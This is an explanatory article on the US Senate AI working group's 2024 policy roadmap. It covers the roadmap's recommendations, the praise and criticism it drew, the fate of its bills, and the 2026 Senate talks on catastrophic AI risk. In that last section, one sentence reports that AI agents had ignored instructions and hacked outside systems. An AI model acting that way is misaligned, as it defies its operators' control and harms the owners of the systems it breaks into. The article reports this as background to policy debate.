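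| Small Business Technological Advancement Act (S. 2330) | Let small firms use certain federally backed loans for software and cloud computing | Encourages committees to make the change |

None of these provisions would restrict what a private company may do with AI. The roadmap's section on elections names no bill, although the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections the day the roadmap was released, and Schumer said he strongly supported them. The group supported "a strong comprehensive federal data privacy law" and listed what it should cover, including data brokers and consumers' rights over their data. It did not name the leading proposal, the American Privacy Rights Act, and Schumer declined to endorse it when reporters asked.

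### Matters to "consider" or "explore"

Most of the possible rules for companies come with weaker verbs. For example, the group encouraged committees to:

- "consider legislation to ban the use of AI for social scoring", meaning the rating of people by their behaviour, which the senators associated with the Chinese government;
- "explore if and when an explainability requirement may be necessary";
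- consider "whether there is a need for additional standards" to hold developers and users of AI liable for harm.

The second of these was a retreat for Schumer, who had wanted such a requirement when he announced his SAFE Innovation Framework.

The senators were firmer about some harms. They told committees to "develop legislation" against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also wrote that existing consumer protection and civil rights laws must apply to AI, and that committees should look for gaps in those laws. If committees found gaps, they should make sure regulators could get the information they needed and, "if necessary", place requirements on high-risk uses case by case.

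### The passages on risk

The group began the section on safeguards by encouraging companies to test their systems in detail and hold back any that could not meet industry standards. The senators named nobody to enforce this request or to decide whether the standards were good enough.

They then asked committees to consider a "risk regime", a set of rules that get stricter as a system becomes more dangerous. Some forum guests had proposed measuring danger by technical features, such as the amount of computation or the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), while others had proposed sorting systems by use. The senators preferred to judge systems by their capabilities, or what they can do. Under such rules, a small model that could help someone design a pathogen might face tighter control than a larger one that could not. The rules would have to protect companies' proprietary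 information, leave room for innovation, and change as research on capabilities advanced.

Melissa Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, liked this approach for biological risks. She told Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, that it was better than relying on stand-ins for capability such as computing power. But the senators acknowledged that capabilities are hard to test. Where tests fell short, they suggested that committees explore "proxy metrics" as a stopgap, which could bring back limits based on computing power. They did not say which capabilities would count, who would test for them, or what a company would have to do if its system exceeded a limit.

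The working group asked committees to develop a framework specifying "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" for pre-deployment evaluation, meaning tests before a model's release. This was narrower than a call for mandatory testing. The wording implies that a requirement could sometimes be justified, but it doesn't specify what would trigger one, whether the company or an outsider would run the tests, or whether the government could block a model that failed.

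**Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) usually means AI with roughly human-level abilities across a wide range of tasks. The senators noted that experts did not agree on a definition or on how to tell whether a system had reached AGI. They asked committees to define it better with experts, assess how likely it was and how large its risks would be, and develop a policy framework based on that analysis. They offered no estimate of their own and did not say which committee should take the lead. Separately, they encouraged legislation to help the intelligence agencies keep monitoring other countries' progress towards AGI.

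The group asked for a framework for deciding "when, or if" the government should restrict exports of powerful AI systems. This would go beyond controls on the chips that run them. The senators also wanted committees to investigate whether the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, needed new powers, and whether security mechanisms built into high-end chips were feasible. They made a firmer request for money for the bureau's staff and computer systems.

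The group's most far-reaching idea was to have committees develop a way to determine when an AI system would pose such a grave risk in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The senators cited Restricted Data, the Energy Department's category for nuclear weapons information, as an example. They did not say how powerful a system would have to be, what would happen to a company that had built one and wanted to sell it, or how classification would work for open-source models, which anyone can download. Elsewhere they asked committees only to investigate the differences between open and closed releases.

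Hopkins was "really encouraged" that the group had included export controls. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, liked much of the roadmap but objected to the export controls and the classification idea (Miller and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*). He thought both were responses to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

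### The members' own interests in the text

Some of the roadmap came from its four signatories' earlier work. Members of the group had sponsored at least four of the six bills it named. The CREATE AI Act and S. 3050 were their own bills. According to Architecture & Governance's *Senate Artificial Intelligence Working Group Releases Landmark Policy Roadmap*, Young also sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act, and Rounds and Heinrich sponsored the AI Grand Challenges Act. The group also asked committees to consider the advice of Young's biotechnology commission, and its request for the rest of the CHIPS and Science Act money continued his work with Schumer.

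Other connections are likely but harder to show. In February Rounds had suggested that the health and finance committees work out how to pay for AI in medicine, and the roadmap recommends examining how Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, reimburse it. The safety measures include bug bounties, which he had promoted for the military. The money for scientific computing at the national laboratories would suit Heinrich's state, though it was also a natural part of a research plan.

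The advice to look for gaps in existing law matches the strategy Young described in 2023. He may not have been its only source, since Richards noted that the Chamber's AI commission had recommended the same thing in March 2023.

### Support from business and the Bipartisan Policy Center

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who had attended the first forum, praised the roadmap and said the company would "help bring this roadmap to life". The Chamber of Commerce welcomed the NAIRR, the research funding, the review of existing law and the call for more high-skilled immigration. Its two reservations were that the roadmap lacked a coherent international strategy and did not settle how the government would get the expertise it needed.

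The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, was more satisfied with the roadmap on expertise. In *BPC Applauds the Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Policy in the U.S. Senate*, it praised the plans to recruit through existing federal fellowships, along with funding for NIST and support for a privacy law. It wanted Congress to keep AI money separate from the general budget for government computers, so that AI would not compete with cybersecurity for funds.

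Some supporters liked what the group had left out. Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was pleased that the senators had not called for a single federal agency to regulate AI. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation thought they had avoided the mistakes of the European Union, which had just approved a broad AI law.

### The criticism and the senators' replies

Civil-society groups were mostly disappointed, and two of the harshest critics had attended the forum on innovation. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, called the roadmap "too flimsy to protect our values". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked with her on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said he felt "betrayed" (Lazzaro, 2024, *Senate AI group punts on regulation*).

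On 20 May the Electronic Privacy Information Center and 52 other organisations and advocates published a reply, Friends of the Earth's *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat* (2024). They argued that a legislative process that began with industry in charge would fail the public and could worsen AI's existing harms, as Axios (2024) reported.

Critics most often complained that the group had avoided binding rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute said she had not read many legislative proposals in the roadmap but "did read a lot of 'send to committee to consider'", according to The Hill. The roadmap does mostly ask committees to consider legislation. Public Citizen's *Senate AI Roadmap Identifies Critical Threats. Now, Congress Must Act* made a milder criticism, that the senators had identified the issues well but, with few exceptions, had not endorsed specific solutions.

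Civil rights groups objected to the roadmap's treatment of discrimination. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias", two of them in the appendix. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said the roadmap "merely" acknowledged that some people had concerns about discrimination. This is a little unfair, because the same passage says that AI should not violate antidiscrimination laws. But the senators proposed no new protections, such as the mandatory audits or the right to a human decision that Venzke wanted. Venkatasubramanian also complained that the senators had ignored the administration's work, and the recommendations do not name the Blueprint or President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

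The charge that the roadmap favoured industry is harder to judge. Much of the money would go to federal agencies and academic research, and few AI companies would welcome having their best models classified. Kak and her co-director, Sarah Myers West, worried more specifically that public research money would end up strengthening the companies that own the computing infrastructure. The senators attached no conditions to prevent this. They wanted to help start-ups compete, but did not discuss the concentration of power among the largest AI companies. Lazzaro pointed out that the group treated the spending as an emergency but regulation as something that could wait.

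Kak and Myers West also called the forums a "stalling tactic". Ben Winters of the Electronic Privacy Information Center had made a similar argument in January, saying that Schumer had created a period of more than a year in which "nothing really can happen". The committees could still hold hearings and write bills, and they did both. But Schumer controlled the Senate's floor schedule, and the frustration among committee staff in April suggests that some of them had been waiting for him.

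Schumer rejected the charge of delay at the press conference. "We're not kicking the ball down the road," he said. He called the committees the logical next step and predicted that some bipartisan bills would pass by the end of the year. The group's work, he said, was meant to "supplement, not supplant" the committees' work. In his floor speech, he argued that the roadmap balanced innovation aimed at breakthroughs such as curing cancer with innovation in guardrails against harms such as job losses and bias. Rounds said he looked forward to the committees taking up the issues through "regular order", the Senate's normal procedure, according to Ripon Advance's *Young, Rounds release AI policy roadmap*.

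These replies explain why the group left the bill-writing to others, but not why it could be definite about $32 billion and so tentative about explainability or testing, since the committees would have had to work out the details of all three. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had also spoken at the innovation forum, thought the real test was whether the four senators would now help pass the guardrails. Schumer later called the committee chairs together and urged them to send bills to the floor on topics that included bias and explainability, according to his *Majority Leader Schumer Statement After Convening Committee Chairs*.

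## What happened to the roadmap's recommendations

None of the six bills named in the roadmap became law before the 118th Congress ended in January 2025, and Congress never came close to providing $32 billion a year. Some of the group's smaller requests were met through executive action or bills by other senators. The four senators stopped working as a group, and by 2026 a different set of senators was negotiating over AI safety.

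### The last months of the 118th Congress

About two months after the roadmap's release, Schumer counted at least five AI bills that had made progress within two weeks, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks*. The Commerce and Homeland Security committees had approved several the day before he spoke. The Senate had also unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, but the House did not pass it before the Congress ended.

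Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked the Senate to pass two bills on AI in elections by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and a Republican objected. Passing them the ordinary way would have taken days of floor time and 60 votes. Schumer controlled the floor and had said he strongly supported the bills, but he did not schedule such a vote.

In December 2024, Schumer told the Senate that he and Speaker Johnson had agreed to finish AI legislation by the end of the year, but that Senate Republicans had walked away after the November elections (Axios, *Capitol Hill's AI flops in review*, 2024). This is only Schumer's account, though it is plausible, because the Republicans had just won the presidency and a Senate majority and could expect better terms if they waited. But an agreement with Johnson didn't guarantee 60 votes in the Senate.

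In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) put part of the blame on the AI Insight Forums. They lead the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which objected to closed meetings in 2023. They argue that without public hearings, neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why Congress needed to act. This is hard to test, because one objection stopped the election bills even though they had published texts and a public committee vote, but more public pressure might have made it harder to object.

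### The six bills

Cory Booker led the AI Grand Challenges Act, with Rounds and Heinrich. Maria Cantwell led the Future of AI Innovation Act, with Young. The Commerce Committee, which she chaired, approved that bill and the CREATE AI Act on 31 July 2024. None of the six advanced further as a standalone bill.

| Bill | Committee of jurisdiction | Result by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CREATE AI Act (S. 2714) | Commerce | Approved by the committee, but not passed by the Senate |
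| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 4178) | Commerce | Approved by the committee, but not passed by the Senate |
| AI Grand Challenges Act (S. 4236) | Commerce | Not passed by the Senate |
| Workforce Data for Analyzing and Tracking Automation Act (S. 2138) | Health, Education, Labor and Pensions | Not passed by the Senate |
| Small Business Technological Advancement Act (S. 2330) | Small Business | Not passed by the Senate |
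| Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act (S. 3050) | Armed Services | No action on the bill, but parts of it became law in the fiscal 2024 NDAA |

Bills expire when a Congress ends, so all six lapsed on 3 January 2025. Anyone who wanted to revive one had to reintroduce it and start over in committee.

S. 3050's plan for military bug bounties and its study of vulnerabilities in military AI became law in December 2023 as part of the fiscal 2024 NDAA. The roadmap came out five months later, in May 2024, so it did not lead to either provision. At that point, the four senators were still asking for the bill's section on financial regulators.

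### The CREATE AI Act and the NAIRR

The CREATE AI Act had about as good a chance of passing as any AI bill of its time. Three members of the group had sponsored it since July 2023, companies and universities liked the idea, and it did not restrict anyone's products.

Under the bill, the NSF would have set up the NAIRR. An office at the agency would have overseen it, and an outside organisation would have run it day to day. A committee of federal agencies would have set its direction. The resource would have offered computing power, data sets, teaching materials and places to test AI systems. Researchers and students at American universities could have used it, as could nonprofits, federal agencies and some small companies with federal research funding.

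After the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, the House Science Committee approved a companion version in September 2024. Neither chamber held a floor vote. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Don Beyer reintroduced the bill in the House in March 2025. Even if the bill had passed, the NAIRR would have needed an appropriation.

Meanwhile, the NSF had launched a smaller version, the NAIRR pilot, without waiting for Congress. President Biden had ordered the pilot in his 2023 executive order on AI, and it started in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits as partners. It gives researchers access to computing time, data and models, some of them donated by companies such as NVIDIA and Microsoft. The Trump administration kept the pilot, and in its AI Action Plan of July 2025 it called for a "lean and sustainable" way to operate the NAIRR. The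 NSF then invited proposals for a centre to run the NAIRR after the pilot.

The NAIRR pilot gave researchers part of what the CREATE AI Act promised, but not a permanent programme. A later administration could close it without Congress repealing a law. The pilot is also far smaller than the $2.6 billion system the NAIRR Task Force had designed. It depends partly on donated computing, which comes close to the situation the AI Now Institute's directors had warned about, in which public research relies on the companies that own the infrastructure.

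### Spending against the $32 billion target

To reach the target, Congress would have had to add about $29 billion a year to what agencies spent in fiscal 2023. It did not pass the emergency appropriations the four senators had proposed for that purpose.

The ordinary budgets of the three agencies central to the roadmap's research plans left little room for new AI spending. In fiscal 2024 Congress gave about $9.1 billion to the NSF, $8.2 billion to the Energy Department's Office of Science and $1.5 billion to NIST. Even if the agencies had spent their whole budgets on AI, the total would have been under $19 billion.

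Congress mostly held these budgets level in fiscal 2025. The Trump administration then asked it to cut the NSF's budget by more than half in fiscal 2026, while trying to protect AI research within the smaller total. Congress refused and approved $8.75 billion for the NSF, slightly less than in 2024. The July 2025 budget law made one of the few clear additions for civilian AI. It gave the Energy Department $150 million, less than 0.5% of the roadmap's $32 billion, to prepare scientific data and develop AI models.

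Agencies can shift money between fields, so AI's share of research spending may have grown even though the totals did not. But such shifts could not have produced a tenfold increase. Congress fell further short of the spending recommendation, the group's firmest, than of any other.

### Requests met by other routes

The clearest match between the roadmap and a later law concerns intimate deepfakes. The working group had supported "consideration of legislation" against sharing intimate images without consent. In May 2025 the TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a crime to publish such images, including AI-generated ones, and required online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced the bill in June 2024, a month after the roadmap, but many legislators were already working on the problem, and there is little sign that the roadmap prompted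 the bill.

The law also placed a new AI-related duty on private companies, which Congress has rarely done. It covers a narrow and widely condemned harm, and it regulates what platforms do with images rather than how developers build or test their models.

The executive branch briefly went further than the roadmap on export controls. The four senators had asked for a framework for deciding when to restrict exports of powerful AI systems. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of some advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The Trump administration announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule.

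The group had requested money for the AI Safety Institute at NIST. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a stronger focus on national security and competitiveness. The center remained responsible for testing models, mainly through voluntary agreements with companies.

In each of these cases, the executive branch or other legislators acted for their own reasons. The roadmap also made so many recommendations that some later policies were bound to match them.

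### The four senators after 2024

Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and John Thune replaced Schumer as majority leader, with Schumer becoming minority leader. The working group had depended heavily on Schumer's control of the floor, and it does not appear to have continued. Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that rivalled American ones at a much lower reported cost, and Schumer called for more bipartisan work on AI. In the speech, published as Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*, he hoped that "our bipartisan efforts on AI" would continue and said he stood ready to work with Republicans. He did not mention the group or any plan for the four to meet.

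The first big AI dispute of the new Congress was about state laws. In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into their budget bill. Cruz promoted a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. All four members of the group voted for removal, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against.

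It is hard to tell from the vote what each senator wanted. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after a compromise collapsed, so a senator could favour a single national rule and still vote with the majority. In a letter to Schumer, Demand Progress (2025), an advocacy group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, took the vote as a sign that the industry tends to lose when Congress votes in public. It also complained that good bills to restrain the industry had too often died, including under Schumer's leadership.

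Of the four senators, Rounds and Heinrich have kept working together the most. In August 2024 they introduced a bill to let financial companies test AI products under their regulators' supervision, with some relief from existing rules. Rounds reintroduced it in 2025. The two also started the American Science Acceleration Project, which aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030, and asked researchers and companies how to do it.

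The project's first bill was the Homestake AI Act (S. 4991), which Rounds introduced on 15 July 2026 with Heinrich as cosponsor. According to Ripon Advance's *Rounds sponsors bipartisan Homestake AI Act to speed cures for myriad diseases* (2026), the bill would create a pilot programme at the Energy Department to collect and catalogue samples from unusual places, including extreme environments and places at risk of destruction in the coming decades. The programme would sequence whole genomes and record metabolites, the small molecules living things produce. Researchers would then use AI to search the data for possible treatments.

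Homestake is a former gold mine in South Dakota that now houses an underground laboratory. The state authority that runs the laboratory supports the bill, as do OpenAI and Microsoft. The bill suits both senators because Rounds has wanted AI to speed up medicine since his wife's illness, and Heinrich is the top Democrat on the committee that oversees the Energy Department's laboratories. Like the AI bills Congress passed before 2023, the bill would support research without restricting companies.

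Young has concentrated on biotechnology, where his worry about AI-designed weapons overlaps with his interest in competition with China. He chaired the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which reported in April 2025 and asked Congress for at least $15 billion over five years. The commission also wanted the government to treat biological data as a strategic resource, partly because AI models need it.

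In September 2026, Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on how the Trump administration was testing powerful models, limiting technology transfers to China and preparing for cyberattacks that use AI, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). The group's third briefing in 2023 had the same format, but as minority leader, Schumer now had to publicly ask the administration to send officials.

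### The 2026 talks on catastrophic risk

By then the main Senate negotiations on AI were between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, none of whom had been in the working group. The talks followed reports that AI agents had ignored instructions and hacked outside systems, and warnings from researchers who had left the leading AI companies.

*US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported the terms, citing Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. States could not enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological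 weapons. The senators were also discussing whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

| | The working group, 2023–24 | The 2026 talks |
|---|---|---|
| Leading senators | Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar |
| Formal powers | Schumer controlled the floor, but none of the four chaired the Commerce Committee | Thune controlled the floor and Cruz chaired the Commerce Committee |
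| Subject | Nearly all of AI policy | Catastrophic risks from the most advanced models |
| Testing before release | Asked committees when a requirement would be justified | Discussed tests with government experts and a power to block release |
| State AI laws | No general ban | A ban on enforcing state laws on certain catastrophic risks |
| Published product | A 31-page list of recommendations | No bill text by mid-September 2026 |

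The 2026 negotiators were better placed to pass a bill and had chosen a narrower subject. Thune and Cruz could take a bill from committee to the floor without persuading another chair, as Schumer had needed to do. But the negotiators were trying to settle questions the roadmap had left open, including who would test a model and what would happen if it failed.

The bipartisan talks on AI safety soon ran into trouble. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described renewed differences over how far the bill should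 go.

Testing was one likely source of difficulty. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Cantwell, by then the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to check whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or nuclear weapons. Cruz's public description of the bill mentioned only biological and nuclear threats.

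The talks were at a standstill by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill" and that the committee could not take it up before the lame duck, the session between the November elections and the new Congress in January. Controlling both the floor and the committee had not been enough to produce a bill, which suggests that the working group's lack of a committee chair was only part of its problem. Both the working group and these negotiators struggled once they had to agree on what companies must do.

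### Schumer's return as majority leader

The November elections changed who would lead the next attempt. Democrats won the Senate (Elliott, *Democrats Win Senate Control in a Major Blow to Trump*, 2026), so in January 2027 Thune will lose control of the floor and Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee. On 1 December Senate Democrats chose Schumer as majority leader over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, by 38 votes to 12 (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026).

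During that contest, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI and that the next leader should have a plan for regulation on the first day (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He wanted independent evaluations of AI systems, measures against cyber and biological risks, and clear rules to hold companies accountable. He also suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control.

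Hickenlooper also proposed a select committee on AI, a special committee for that one subject, to work alongside the existing ones. Unlike the working group, it would have an official place in the Senate and its own resources. He did not specify whether it could write and amend bills, so it is unclear how much more it could do than the group. The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to regulate AI quickly.

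Voters care about AI more than they did in 2023. Hickok and Rotenberg cite an NBC News exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The roadmap mentioned data centres once, when it encouraged a federal agency to include their energy use in its surveys.

Schumer will still need Republican votes. Hickenlooper thought the Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, still four short of 60. Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes. He said after the leadership vote that Schumer "deserves it", but a week earlier he had said it would be "very hard" to work with Schumer.
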